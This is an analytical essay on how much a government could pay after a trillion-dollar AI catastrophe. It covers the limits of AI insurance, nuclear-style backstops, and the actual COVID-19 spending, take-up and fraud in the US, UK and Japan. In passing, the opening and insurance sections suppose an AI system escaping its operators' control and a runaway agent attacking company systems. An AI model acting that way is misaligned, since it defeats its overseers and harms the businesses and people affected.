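# What the COVID-19 fiscal response shows about how large an AI catastrophe a state could pay for

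## Why pandemic spending is used to judge what a state could pay after an AI catastrophe

By 2026, insurers and AI developers had begun to ask openly whether a government could pay if an AI system caused trillions of dollars of harm. No AI system has caused a loss anywhere near that size, so the evidence has to come from states that faced other disasters. The COVID-19 pandemic is the largest recent test of how much money a state can raise in an emergency. Between 2020 and 2022, the governments of the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan and many other countries borrowed and paid out sums without precedent in peacetime to support households and firms.

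An AI catastrophe might come from an AI-assisted attack on power grids, a pathogen built with an AI system's help, or a system that escapes its operators' control. Insurers call any rare loss of roughly hundreds of millions of dollars or more a "catastrophe". The losses considered here are far larger, and they fall on governments because hardly anyone else could cover them.

### Where private insurance runs out

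A few companies sell insurance against AI errors. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), a study by the think tank CSIS, puts the highest limits on these policies at $25 million to $50 million for each insured company. Armilla AI, which is backed by syndicates at Lloyd's of London, offers up to $25 million, and the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) offers up to $50 million. Covering a $1 trillion loss would take 20,000 policies of $50 million, all paid in full.

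The large developers also hold ordinary corporate insurance, but it adds little on this scale. CSIS puts OpenAI's reported coverage at about $300 million and notes that Anthropic agreed to pay a $1.5 billion legal settlement out of its own funds. George Lewin-Smith, chief executive of the AI insurer Testudo, said in Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle* that the biggest AI companies would happily buy billions of dollars of cover, but that such cover doesn't exist.

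Insurers keep coverage limits low partly because many AI losses may occur at once. They can cover house fires cheaply because fires in different towns mostly happen independently, so premiums from all policyholders pay for the few who have losses. But three companies supply the models behind more than 80 percent of business AI deployments, and a defect in one model could hit thousands of policyholders at the same time. RAND's *The Insurability of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) identifies five mechanisms through which AI could cause losses to accumulate across different kinds of insurance. Insurers also have little loss data and can seldom see how a client uses its AI systems.

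Many insurers are therefore excluding AI risks from their policies. Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures* cites a count of 2,369 generative AI exclusions that insurers had filed for general liability policies across 49 US states by mid-2026. Older policies that never mention AI may still pay, though not reliably. In *When AI Goes Rogue* (2026), the law firm Stewarts expects that if a runaway AI agent attacks a company's systems, the company could often claim on its own cyber policy. The company that built or ran the agent is less likely to be covered, because its liability insurance generally requires a wrongful act on its part, which may be hard to establish when the software acted on its own.

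When Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public on 26 October 2026 (IT Masters Mag, *IPO de Anthropic*, 2026), it warned that "no single insurer, and potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate" might have the capacity or expertise to cover a catastrophic AI incident (quoted in the National Law Review). The warning is limited evidence because a risk factor is not an estimate of what insurers hold, and companies going public routinely list every risk they can think of, as the finance professor Jay Ritter told CBS News (*Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*).

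A developer also could not simply pay the claims from its own funds. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026) reports that Anthropic had revenue of $16.3 billion and a net loss of $80.7 billion in the first half of 2026, though the loss includes changes in the value of its financial instruments. Investors were expected to value the company at more than $1 trillion. But that value depends on people continuing to adopt AI, and a catastrophe would destroy much of the value just as the claims arrived.

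Growth in insurance for smaller AI losses does not make insurers any more able to cover a trillion-dollar one. Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey, two insurance law specialists whom CSIS cites, argued in May 2026 that fears about insuring AI would prove exaggerated or unwarranted, since existing policies already pay some AI claims and a dedicated market should grow as it did for cyberattacks. They may well be right about chatbots that misquote a refund policy or agents that delete a database. New products keep coming, and National Law Review's *Affirmative AI Insurance Continues to Grow as AI Agents Create New Risks* describes one for small and medium-sized businesses, due on sale in January 2027.

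### Layers of cover and the nuclear precedent

*Underwriting the Agent Economy*, a July 2026 report by Trout, Koyejo and 35 others, has the most detailed plan for the larger losses. They think policies with limits in the billions are achievable by 2030 if the industry cooperates, and that catastrophes in the low tens of billions of dollars would strain private insurers but not exceed what they can cover. For losses beyond that, they look to the state, which they call society's de facto "insurer of last resort", the party that covers losses no private party can.

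Several of the authors have money at stake. AIUC, QBE and Generali sell insurance, Aon brokers it, and Anthropic and OpenAI, each with one author on the list, are the sort of company that would buy it. An insurer gains if the state takes the largest losses, because its own exposure then has a ceiling. A developer gains because the cover gets cheaper. So the claim that private capacity gives out in the low tens of billions comes from interested parties, though it is hard to think who else would know. (The authors did not all endorse every claim in the report, which has a note to that effect.)

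Their model is the Price-Anderson Act, the 1957 American law on liability for nuclear accidents. In Trout and colleagues' account, the scheme works in three steps:

- Ordinary insurers pay the first $500 million or so.
- The nuclear industry collectively pays the next $13 billion or so. CSIS explains that operators fund this layer through retrospective assessments, which are charges that fall due after an accident.
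- The government stands behind both layers for the remainder.

The arrangement brought insurers into a market they had refused to enter, and Trout and colleagues report that it has earned the government a modest net income. They compare it favourably with the federal terrorism insurance programme, which was set up after insurers left that market following the attacks of 11 September 2001. That programme charges no comparable fee, and they regard it as a straight subsidy. There is some evidence that it has made policyholders less careful.

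For an accident costing $20 billion, the two private layers of the nuclear scheme would pay about $13.5 billion and the state $6.5 billion. For a loss of $1 trillion, the private layers would still pay about $13.5 billion, leaving the state with more than 98 percent of the bill. A bigger industry pool barely changes this. CSIS describes an AI version with $500 million of private cover and an industry fund in the low tens of billions. If that fund held $30 billion, the state's share of a trillion-dollar loss would still be about 97 percent. The private layers matter a great deal for how carefully companies behave, but they cover so little of the largest losses that the top layer is only useful if the state itself can pay.

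CSIS supports a federal scheme modelled on the Price-Anderson Act but doubts that the nuclear version could be copied unchanged. Reactor locations are known, and a reactor accident is easy to recognise. A faulty AI model could cause losses at thousands of unrelated businesses with no common regulator, and somebody would have to certify that these were all one event before the government paid anything. CSIS wants Congress to define such an event, set the loss threshold and name the certifying authority in advance. It points to the drug company Merck, which fought its insurers over roughly $1.4 billion of losses from the 2017 NotPetya cyberattack and settled only in January 2024. Victims of an AI catastrophe could wait as long, even if the state could easily borrow the money to pay them.

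### Charging developers for the state's promise

Two years before the July report, its lead author, Trout, had proposed in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024) that the state cover the worst risks without insurers. Trout observes that governments cannot credibly promise to withhold relief from victims of a major disaster, or to let a critical industry fail. Since the public already bears these risks, he argues, it may as well charge for covering them. Every developer training a model above a set amount of computing power would have to pay the state a fee for each training run, and in return the state would indemnify it by taking over the cost of covered harms.

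The fee should rise with the risk, but developers know more about their models than any official does. Trout proposes regularly surveying experts, including developers, using a method called the Bayesian Truth Serum. It pays people whose answers are more common than the respondents as a group predicted. If each respondent believes that most of the others are honest, honest answers earn the most. Developers would still be tempted to report low risks to reduce their fees. Trout suggests ignoring a developer's own estimate when setting its fee, or making the reward for accuracy large enough to outweigh the temptation. He accepts that the method needs more testing.

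All this is meant to make developers careful. Trout thinks the old nuclear indemnity fees did this badly, because officials calculated them from a plant's maximum power output, so an operator saved nothing by running the plant more safely. The AI fees, however, would cover little of the cost of a disaster. Suppose experts put the chance that a training run causes a $1 trillion loss at one in ten thousand. A fee equal to the expected loss would be $100 million, and the state would need ten thousand such fees to cover one such loss. Trout also recommends spending the revenue on public programmes, including safety research that developers help to choose, rather than saving it. The government would therefore have to raise nearly all the money when the disaster came, mostly by borrowing, as it did in 2020.

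Trout's other proposals would also leave some losses uncompensated unless the state stepped in. For losses that insurers can still handle, Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, would make developers liable regardless of fault, require them to insure, and cap what they owe. Losses above the cap would not be covered, but he doubts that a cap much above $200 billion would make anyone more careful. In *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk*, Trout, Rune Kvist and Dattani (2026) argue for a mutual, an insurer owned by its customers, with the AI companies' money at risk. The mutual could pay for losses only up to the limit of its funds.

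Some catastrophes would also leave the state unable to pay. Lawyers call a party "judgment-proof" when it cannot pay what a court orders, and Trout concedes in a footnote that governments too are judgment-proof in the face of existential risks, which threaten humanity's survival. A fee might still make such a disaster less likely, but it could not compensate anyone afterwards. The question of what a state could pay therefore covers only catastrophes that leave a working government, a currency people accept and somebody willing to lend.

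### How a state pays

A government can respond to a disaster with budget measures and with loans and guarantees, and the two cost it very different amounts. Budget measures are extra spending and forgone tax, such as a cheque to a household or a cancelled tax bill. They immediately add their full value to the deficit, the amount by which a government's spending in a year exceeds its revenue. Loans and guarantees include state lending, purchases of shares in companies, and promises to repay a bank if a private borrower does not. They cost the state only the money it does not recover.

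Suppose a government announces $100 billion in budget measures and $100 billion in loan guarantees. The budget measures cost $100 billion. If firms use only half of the guarantees, and a tenth of that lending goes bad with nothing recovered, the guarantees cost $5 billion. The announced total of $200 billion would then be nearly double the true cost. This difference matters for an AI catastrophe because victims aren't expected to repay compensation for a death or a wrecked business, so it is a budget measure.

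Governments cover deficits by borrowing, and economists usually judge the result by the debt ratio, which is government debt divided by a year's gross domestic product (GDP, the value of what an economy produces). If a country with a GDP of $1 trillion and debt of $1 trillion borrows another $100 billion after a disaster, its debt ratio rises from 100 to 110 percent. If the disaster also shrinks GDP by 5 percent, the ratio reaches about 116 percent. Trout and colleagues expect an AI disaster to have a similar effect, with lost output far exceeding the direct damage.

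A backstop is a promise that the state will cover losses above a stated level. It adds nothing to the deficit when a legislature passes it and becomes government spending only when someone claims. CSIS argues that if the optimists about private insurance are right, a federal AI backstop would never pay out and so would cost nothing. That seems too favourable, given the evidence of carelessness under the terrorism insurance programme. Whether the state can keep its promise to cover losses depends on its payout capacity, which is the largest sum it can raise and deliver within a given time and for a given increase in debt and inflation.

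### A minimum or a maximum

Pandemic spending could support two different inferences about how much a state could pay after an AI catastrophe. The first is that a state could pay at least as much as it did from 2020 to 2022. Governments found that money at short notice, and if they stopped because the emergency eased, while lenders were still willing to lend, their limit is higher.

The other inference is that the same sums are a maximum. Interest rates in the richest countries were close to zero when the pandemic began, and central banks bought huge amounts of government bonds. If the spending depended on those conditions, or if it caused much of the inflation that followed, then borrowing conditions in 2020 were about as good as they get, and governments now start from a worse position. An AI catastrophe might also damage systems that the pandemic did not. Tax offices, banks and payment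 systems kept running in 2020, but a large cyberattack could stop all of them.

Both inferences could be wrong. States might have been able to borrow more in 2020 than they did, and might now be unable to borrow even as much as they did then. Most pandemic aid also maintained people's incomes rather than compensating each person for their losses, so a government could match its 2020 spending and still leave most of the damage uncompensated.

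Each inference can be tested separately. The claim that pandemic spending was the most a state could pay gains support if lenders demanded sharply higher interest as the debt grew, or if the spending caused most of the later inflation. Wars in which states borrowed more than in 2020 and later repaid the debt are evidence against it. The claim that a state could pay at least as much as it did in the pandemic is weaker if governments announced far more than they delivered. It may never have held for poorer countries, which could not borrow on American or Japanese terms even in 2020.

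## Budget accounts: what was announced and what was spent

In 2020 governments announced their rescue packages as single totals that combined budget measures with loans and guarantees. These totals can serve as a minimum for what a state could pay after an AI catastrophe only if the money was actually spent. American, British and Japanese accounts show that the three governments spent most of the money they had announced for budget measures, but that businesses took up only a fraction of the loans and guarantees.

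### How the IMF counts pandemic measures

Comparisons between countries usually start from the IMF's *Database of Country Fiscal Measures in Response to the COVID-19 Pandemic*, in which the International Monetary Fund lists what governments had announced or done by 27 September 2021. The list covers measures planned for 2020, 2021 and later years, under three headings:

- **Above the line:** budget measures.
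- **Below the line:** state loans and purchases of shares or other assets.
- **Contingent liabilities:** guarantees on private loans, and lending by state-owned banks on the government's behalf.

The last two groups make up the loans and guarantees. The United Kingdom's budget measures, for example, come to £407 billion, including £102 billion for health. Its loans and guarantees come to £353 billion, nearly all of it guarantees.

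The totals leave out automatic stabilisers, the budget changes that happen in any recession without a new decision. Tax receipts fall along with incomes, and more people claim unemployment benefit. States had to borrow for these too, so they raised more money in 2020 than the totals suggest. The omission also understates the response of countries with generous permanent benefits. Germany's *Kurzarbeit* scheme, which tops up the wages of staff on reduced hours, existed before the pandemic, but the government changed its rules, so the IMF treats part of its cost, though not all, as a new measure.

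The database lists tax deferrals but leaves them out of its totals, since the state still expects to collect the money. The UK let businesses and self-employed people postpone about £7.5 billion in tax. The totals also exclude any changes after September 2021. Japan passed another large supplementary budget that December, and the US Congress cancelled some of its relief money in 2023.

The IMF warns against using the list to compare countries, because their circumstances differed. Some entries have little to do with the disease, such as Japan's ¥4 trillion university fund and Britain's grants for greener homes.

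### The six American relief laws

Congress passed six relief laws in just over a year. The IMF gives these estimates of the extra spending in the first five, leaving out forgone tax:

- **6 March 2020, Coronavirus Preparedness and Response Supplemental Appropriations Act:** $8 billion, mostly for treatments and public health.
- **18 March 2020, Families First Coronavirus Response Act:** about $218 billion, more than four-fifths of it for Medicaid, Medicare and similar programmes.
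- **27 March 2020, CARES Act:** about $1.64 trillion, including $437 billion for unemployment insurance and $349 billion for forgivable loans to small businesses.
- **April 2020, Paycheck Protection Program and Health Care Enhancement Act:** about $483 billion, two-thirds of it for more small-business aid.
- **27 December 2020, Consolidated Appropriations Act, 2021:** about $862 billion, with $329 billion for households and $347 billion for businesses.

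The sixth, the American Rescue Plan Act of 11 March 2021, was a package of about $1.9 trillion that included $794 billion for households.

Even these authorised sums were partly forecasts. Five of the six laws combined fixed appropriations with changes to permanent programmes, as the Congressional Research Service explains in *Tallying Federal Funding for COVID-19*. Congress can set the exact amount it gives the Centers for Disease Control, but the cost of raising unemployment benefit depends on how many people lose their jobs. The estimate for forgivable loans in the April 2020 law was far too high, because firms used only $176 billion of the $310 billion on offer.

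The best figures for actual spending come from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress. According to GAO's *COVID-19* (2025), the six laws had provided $4.65 trillion by 31 March 2025, of which agencies had committed $4.59 trillion and spent $4.51 trillion, or 97 percent. The percentage would be slightly lower if GAO counted the funding that Congress later took back. The largest items were direct payments to individuals ($861 billion), small-business loan programmes ($828 billion) and unemployment insurance ($687 billion).

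This spending is about $820 billion below the $5.33 trillion of budget measures in the IMF database, probably mostly because the two sources count different measures. The database includes about $440 billion of forgone tax, while GAO leaves out several tax reliefs, such as a credit for employers who kept their staff, and increases in Medicaid and Medicare spending. The gap is therefore weak evidence that the United States delivered less than it announced.

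Small-business loans show how much recorded spending can depend on bookkeeping. Under the Paycheck Protection Program, banks lent money that the government guaranteed, and a firm that spent its loan mainly on wages didn't have to repay it. At the end of May 2020 the Small Business Administration had committed $521 billion to the programme, but GAO explained that loan guarantees did not yet count as expenditure. This was the main reason why recorded spending in the six largest areas was only $643 billion, against commitments of $1.3 trillion. Two months later, GAO figures reproduced by HSToday showed $522 billion of spending on business loans. Firms had received much of this money from their banks before the government recorded it as spent.

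### The British cost tracker

The UK has a single list of pandemic measures with their expected and actual costs. The National Audit Office (NAO), which audits government spending for Parliament, began this "cost tracker" in September 2020, and HM Treasury, the finance ministry, later took it over. The Treasury expects its latest edition to be the last. That edition puts the lifetime cost of all measures at £385 billion, of which departments had already spent £380 billion (HM Treasury, 2026).

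In May 2021 the expected total was £372 billion, according to the UK Parliament committee report *COVID 19*. That was more than £100 billion above the tracker's January estimate. Over the next five years the estimate rose by only about 3 percent, and much of the latest increase came from health spending and larger losses on loans. Fifteen months into the emergency, the government could therefore predict the final cost quite well, though its estimate a few months earlier had been much too low.

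The figures for actual spending have some weaknesses. The NAO has not audited the Treasury's figures, and seven measures have no spending data, mostly because departments have merged them into ordinary budgets. The tracker also records gross costs, which include existing staff and money that departments moved to the pandemic response, even though the Treasury raised nothing extra for them. Finally, the Treasury treats money as spent once it leaves the responsible department, even if it went to another public body that has not yet spent it.

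The UK spent about £354 billion, or 87 percent of the £407 billion it had announced according to the IMF database. This excludes roughly £26 billion in expected losses on guaranteed loans, the amount the government expected in May 2021 to write off, as City A.M. reported in *Covid-19*. The tracker includes such losses in its £380 billion, but the IMF does not treat them as budget measures. Including them would raise the share to 93 percent.

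Much of the money supported incomes through employers. Of the £372 billion expected in 2021, £150.8 billion was for businesses and £54.9 billion for individuals, according to *Chart* (2021) by ICAEW, an accountants' professional body. The business share includes the furlough scheme, under which the state paid the wages of staff with no work to do.

### Japan's packages and what its auditors found

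Japanese governments announce a package by its "project size", which includes the government's own spending, lending by state banks, guarantees and the private spending that officials expect to follow. This makes the announced figure far larger than the new government spending. All the Japanese measures in the IMF database, excluding private spending, total ¥243 trillion, about 45 percent of GDP. The government's three supplementary budgets for fiscal 2020 (April 2020 to March 2021) added ¥73 trillion of spending, as Jiji Press reported in *予算繰り越し、30兆円 過去最大、コロナ補正執行遅れ* (2021).

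Much of that new money went unspent for a year or more. The government carried ¥30.8 trillion of its general budget into fiscal 2021, four times the previous record, set after the 2011 earthquake and tsunami. This included ¥6.4 trillion for interest-free loans to small firms and ¥3.3 trillion for restaurants that had agreed to close early. Another supplementary budget followed in fiscal 2021, before the government had spent all the money it had carried over. Of the ¥173.4 trillion available that year for all purposes, it spent ¥144.6 trillion and carried over ¥22.4 trillion, according to Japan's Ministry of Finance.

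Official reviews at three dates give a picture of the pandemic budget:

- By March 2021, ministries had spent about ¥42 trillion of ¥65 trillion, according to the Board of Audit's findings in Jiji Press' *税の無駄2108億円 コロナで件数減、20年度決算報告* (2021).
- By March 2022, they had spent ¥76.5 trillion of ¥94.5 trillion. The Board of Audit found that ¥13.3 trillion of the rest had moved into the next year and ¥4.7 trillion had lapsed unused, as Arab News Japan reported.
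- By March 2023, they had spent ¥91.5 trillion of ¥105.7 trillion, and ¥10 trillion had lapsed. These figures come from a later government survey, the Cabinet Office's *新型コロナウイルス感染症対策関連予算の執行状況等について* (2024).

The reviews cover different sets of projects (770, 1,367 and 763), so their figures are not strictly comparable. Still, the share spent rose from about 65 percent to 87 percent, which suggests that most of the early shortfall was due to delay.

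The share of their allocations that ministries spent varied greatly by type of programme. They paid out 99 percent of the ¥12.9 trillion allocated for a ¥100,000 payment to every resident. They spent none of a further ¥2.3 trillion meant for local authorities to pay businesses that complied with pandemic restrictions. The transport and tourism ministry spent 59 percent of its pandemic budget. The Board of Audit's most extreme case was a subsidy for employers whose staff took leave when schools closed. The subsidy began half a month before the fiscal year ended, so 99.9 percent of its first allocation went unused, and six people received a total of about ¥200,000.

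This underspending is weak evidence that a state could not have paid more. Some of the money was for closures that never happened, and some arrived too late in the year to be spent. The payment to every resident shows that Japan could spend nearly all of a very large sum when eligibility was simple.

The Japanese outturn also overstates spending. Ministries recorded ¥3.4 trillion as spent on 16 large projects, but local governments used only about 86 percent of it and returned ¥479 billion. American figures could have the same problem, because the federal government counted about $350 billion in recovery funds for state, local and tribal governments as spent when it paid the money out.

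### Announced sums beside outturns

The announced sums in the table come from the IMF database, and the budget outturns come from the American, British and Japanese accounts above. All percentages divide several years of measures by one year's GDP, using the GDP figures implied by the database. The final column covers different dates and programmes, so it is much rougher than the others.

| Country | Budget measures announced | Budget measures: outturn | Loans and guarantees announced | Loans and guarantees: take-up |
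|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | $5.33 trillion (25.5%) | $4.51 trillion by March 2025 (21.6%) | $510 billion (2.4%) | $809 billion by September 2020, on a much wider definition (3.9%) |
| United Kingdom | £407 billion (19.3%) | £380 billion by May 2026, including loan losses (18.0%) | £353 billion (16.7%) | About £112 billion by March 2021 (5.3%) |
| Japan | ¥90.1 trillion (16.7%) | ¥91.5 trillion by March 2023 (17.0%) | ¥152.6 trillion (28.3%) | ¥21.9 trillion from state lenders by March 2023 (4.1%) |
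| Germany | €516 billion (15.3%) | No comparable figure | €927 billion (27.8%) | No comparable figure |
| Italy | €180 billion (10.9%) | No comparable figure | €582 billion (35.3%) | About €145 billion by September 2021 (8.8%) |

Japan's actual spending is higher than its announced sum because the Cabinet Office's survey includes budgets passed after the IMF's list ended. Japan spent 87 percent of the ¥105.7 trillion that ministries eventually had available.

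The German and Italian rows also leave out any money those countries received from joint European borrowing. The IMF lists the European Union separately, with €428 billion of budget measures and €765 billion of loans and guarantees.

### Why guarantees inflate the benchmark

Counting loans and guarantees changes which country's response looks largest. On budget measures alone, the United States comes first with 25.5 percent of GDP and Italy last with 10.9 percent. Adding loans and guarantees puts Italy first with 46 percent and the United States last with 28 percent. Anyone who used the combined figure to measure payout capacity would conclude that Italy could pay far more, relative to its economy, than the United States.

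Much of Italy's total was only a limit on what the state would guarantee. The government announced guarantees of about €579 billion, but the IMF notes that contracted guarantees had reached only about a quarter of that. Germany's €827 billion of guarantees is likewise the sum of three limits: €400 billion in a new stabilisation fund, €357 billion for programmes of the state development bank KfW, and €70 billion from state governments.

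British businesses used about a third of the £330 billion in guarantees available through four schemes. These schemes had issued or bought about £112 billion of debt when they expired in March 2021. The database has £352 billion of guarantees for the UK, but that includes £22 billion for two other programmes.

American take-up is harder to measure because the potential lending was much larger than the sum Congress set aside. The CARES Act provided $454 billion to absorb losses on lending by the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, and each dollar could support several dollars of loans. *The Federal Response To COVID-19* estimated that the first four relief laws could have led to $3.92 trillion of lending. By 1 September 2020, agencies had reported $809 billion, about a fifth of that amount. The $500 billion fund for distressed industries had committed only $30 billion by the end of July.

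In Japan, state lenders provided ¥21.9 trillion in special loans to small businesses between January 2020 and March 2023, according to The Japan Times (2023). That is about a fifth of the ¥112 trillion in cheap loans and guarantees that the government had announced for firms. Private banks also took part in the programme, so total take-up was higher.

Guarantees can work even when take-up is low. A bank may keep lending to a shaky firm because it knows the state will cover the loss if things get worse, and a very high ceiling reassures people that the scheme won't run out. But an unused guarantee pays nothing to a person who has been injured or whose business has closed for good.

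The cost of the loans that firms did take depended mainly on their terms. In Japan, lenders had classified ¥69.7 billion as uncollectable by the time of the 2023 audit, and more than ¥1 trillion was at risk. If they recovered none of this, they would lose about 5 percent of what they had lent. In the UK, the state had backed £92 billion of loans by May 2021, of which £26 billion, or 28 percent, was expected to be written off. One reason for the difference is that the UK's Bounce Back Loan Scheme fully guaranteed loans of up to £50,000 to small firms, so banks had little to lose if a borrower defaulted. In the 2026 tracker, HM Treasury raised the scheme's expected lifetime cost by another £3.8 billion, while repayments on this and other schemes reduced the outstanding total to £66 billion.

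Most of the small-business lending in the United States was a grant in practice. The $828 billion that GAO records as spending on business loans is mostly "subsidy cost", the government's estimate of what a loan will cost it over the long term. This is a fraction of the sum lent for an ordinary loan but nearly the whole sum for a loan the government plans to forgive, which is why the IMF put these loans among the budget measures.

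Write-offs alone understate the subsidy. Japan's special loans were effectively interest-free, and the British government paid the first year's interest on many guaranteed loans. The state also largely waived the amount a lender would normally charge for the risk of default.

The ceiling a state announces for loan guarantees can be far higher than what the guarantees end up costing. Italy announced €579 billion but actually guaranteed €145 billion. If it lost between 5 and 28 percent of that amount, the Japanese and British loss rates, the cost would be roughly €7 billion to €41 billion. The ceiling was still a real risk, because if firms had drawn all of it and defaulted at the British rate, Italy would have owed about €160 billion, almost as much as all its budget measures combined.

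### How much money the states paid out

The best figure for American spending is GAO's $4.51 trillion, or 21.6 percent of GDP. It leaves out some tax relief, but it covers spending under all six COVID-19 relief laws and comes from the government's own accounts. It rightly includes payments to fraudsters, because the state spent that money too.

The closest figure for US spending in the peak twelve months is about $3 trillion, or 14 percent of GDP. KVIA's *Congress has already approved $4 trillion in Covid relief*, written shortly before the American Rescue Plan passed, reported that the government had spent about $3 trillion of the nearly $4 trillion authorised over the previous year. These figures probably include forgone tax, because the first four laws appropriated about $2.6 trillion and the December law about $0.9 trillion, which together fall short of $4 trillion. But a twelve-month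 period ending a few weeks later would include some payments under the American Rescue Plan. The government spent quickly in the first months, reaching $1.3 trillion by 30 June 2020, about three months after the CARES Act.

The UK paid out £380 billion in total, or about £354 billion excluding expected loan losses. Spending in its peak year is less certain because departments reported late. The tracker's total was £172 billion in May 2021 and £261 billion in September, according to a later UK Parliament report. Much of that £89 billion increase was probably older spending that departments had only just reported, since the government is unlikely to have spent so much in four months while the economy was reopening. Spread evenly over the eighteen months from March 2020, £261 billion comes to about £174 billion a year. Spending in the peak twelve months must therefore have been somewhere between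 £170 billion and £260 billion, or 8 to 12 percent of GDP.

Japan's ¥91.5 trillion includes money for lending, which should be deducted. The Cabinet Office's survey lists ¥8.3 trillion to help firms borrow through private banks and state lenders, and ¥2 trillion for emergency loans to individuals. Without these, the total is about ¥81 trillion, or 15 percent of GDP, though that may still include smaller lending schemes. Spending peaked in fiscal 2020, at close to the ¥42 trillion, or 8 percent of GDP, that auditors found had been spent by March 2021. Japan spent less in its peak year than its headline packages suggest, and continued spending for longer.

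The closest available figures for German and Italian spending are the announced budget measures, €516 billion and €180 billion. If both countries spent 85 to 93 percent of these sums, as the American and British comparisons suggest, Germany paid out about €440 billion to €480 billion and Italy about €150 billion to €170 billion. The announced totals cover 2020, 2021 and later years without a breakdown by year, so any figure for either country's peak year would be a guess.

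## Payment records: how fast and how accurately money arrived

A state that can borrow enough money may still be slow to deliver it. Japan raised enough for its pandemic programmes in 2020 but left much of the money unspent for a year or more. The same could happen after an AI catastrophe, when people who have lost a home or a job need money within weeks. In 2020, governments paid quickly when they already held people's names, incomes and bank details, but paid more slowly or lost more to fraud when they had to find out who qualified.

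### American household payments

The CARES Act became law on 27 March 2020 and gave most adults $1,200. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the federal tax agency, began sending the money 15 days later, according to the Congressional Research Service (2020). In 2008 the IRS took about ten weeks to start sending similar payments. By 5 June 2020, ten weeks after the CARES Act became law, it had delivered nearly 159 million payments worth about $267 billion.

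The IRS could move quickly because it worked from tax returns it already had. It calculated each payment from income and family size, and nobody had to show a loss from the pandemic. The Fiscal Times' *The First Round of Coronavirus Relief Payments by the Numbers* (2021) reports 161.9 million payments totaling $271.4 billion in the first round, 76 percent of them made electronically. Two more rounds followed, along with monthly advances of a child tax credit. GAO reported that direct payments had reached $931 billion by December 2021.

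People outside the tax system waited longer. About 12 million had earned too little to file a tax return and had to register with the IRS. The Tax Policy Center's *Who Did Not Get the Economic Impact Payments by Mid-to-Late May* describes a survey in which nearly 7 in 10 adults under 65 said in the second half of May that their families had received the money. Of those who seemed eligible but had received nothing, 38 percent would get it only if they applied online or filed a tax return the following year. Many of those still waiting had no bank account or internet access, and they were probably among the people who needed the money most.

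The best-known mistake, paying people who had died, cost little compared with the total sent. By 30 April the government had made almost 1.1 million such payments, worth nearly $1.4 billion. Security Magazine's *$1.4 billion in COVID-19 stimulus checks went to deceased people* quotes GAO's explanation that officials had not checked death records for the first three batches because the IRS believed the law did not allow it to withhold those payments. The loss was about 0.5 percent of the money sent by the end of May, according to Tax Notes. That figure covers only this kind of mistake, so it is not a full error rate.

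### American unemployment benefit and business loans

The CARES Act also added $600 a week to unemployment benefits and extended eligibility to self-employed people. Each state runs its own system, and some used computers that were decades old. Congress chose a flat $600 partly because many states could not quickly reprogram their systems to pay a percentage of each worker's former wage. Paying the self-employed was even harder because states had no wage records for them, so at first applicants only had to declare that they had lost work.

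GAO's *Unemployment Insurance* estimates that fraudsters took between $100 billion and $135 billion from April 2020 to May 2023. This was 11 to 15 percent of the roughly $900 billion paid in unemployment benefits, a total that includes the ordinary benefits states would have paid anyway. GAO examined a sample of payments and used a statistical model to estimate fraud in the rest. Government Executive's *Pandemic unemployment fraud as high as $135B, watchdog says* (2023) reported that the Labor Department objected to the sampling and said the model "likely overestimates the level of fraud", though the department accepted that fraud had been rampant at the start.

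An earlier GAO estimate was just over $60 billion. GAO had applied the lowest plausible fraud rate for the regular benefit to all the programmes. This probably made the estimate too low, because the new benefit for self-employed people had weaker checks. By 1 May 2023 states had recovered $1.2 billion in fraudulent payments, about 2 percent of the earlier estimate and 1 percent of GAO's later one. They had also recovered $5.6 billion of other overpayments.

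The Paycheck Protection Program started faster. Banks took their first applications on 3 April 2020, a week after the law passed, and eventually made about $800 billion of loans. The government used banks partly because it had no up-to-date national payroll record it could use to pay employers directly. Firms certified their own need for the money. GAO found that the Small Business Administration (SBA) had approved over $525 billion of these loans, about two-thirds of the total, before its full process for detecting fraud was in place.

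Estimates of fraud differ widely. In 2023 the inspector general of the Small Business Administration (SBA) put potential fraud at $64 billion in the Paycheck Protection Program, or 8 percent of that programme's money, and at more than $136 billion in the COVID-19 Economic Injury Disaster Loans. Together that was at least 17 percent of the two programmes' money, a finding that a senior SBA official disputed (Fortune, 2023). Accounting Today's *Fraudulent COVID aid from the SBA* gives the SBA's own estimate for the two programmes as $36 billion, or about 3 percent.

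The inspector general's $200 billion estimate counted any loan that triggered at least one of 11 warning signs. The Washington Times (2023) lists some of them, including a suspicious phone number, an unusual bank account and a foreign internet address. Foreign and other suspicious internet addresses alone accounted for more than $73 billion. An honest owner applying from abroad could have triggered the same warning, so the estimate probably overstates proven fraud. But the warning signs would also miss a genuine firm that lied about needing help, and the SBA had an obvious interest in a low number. By May 2023 investigators had helped the agency seize or recover nearly $30 billion.

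### British furlough and Bounce Back Loans

The British government announced its furlough scheme on 20 March 2020 and took the first claims a month later. Employers claimed the grant and paid their staff as usual. HMRC, the tax authority, already received payroll data from employers, so it could check claims against its own records. In a foreword summarised by rightsnet (2021), HMRC's chief executive, Jim Harra, wrote that it built its support schemes from scratch in under seven weeks.

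Furlough cost £69 billion and covered 11.7 million jobs. HMRC's *Error and fraud in the COVID-19 schemes* (2023) puts the most likely loss to error and fraud at 5.1 percent, or £3.5 billion, with a range of 3.0 to 7.8 percent. HMRC audited randomly chosen claims, scaled up the results and added an allowance for what its auditors missed. This is better evidence than the American warning signs, because a random sample also catches fraud that looks normal. The auditors found very little organised crime. The largest problem was employers claiming for staff who were still working. The National Audit Office's *Delivery of employment support schemes in response to the COVID-19 pandemic* (2022) cites an HMRC estimate of £2.3 billion for these claims.

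Before it had any random audits, HMRC estimated that 8.7 percent of furlough spending in 2020–21 was lost to error and fraud. Its final estimate for that year was 5.1 percent. GAO's estimate of fraud in American unemployment benefit rose over time. Early fraud figures after an AI catastrophe would therefore be a poor guide to the final loss.

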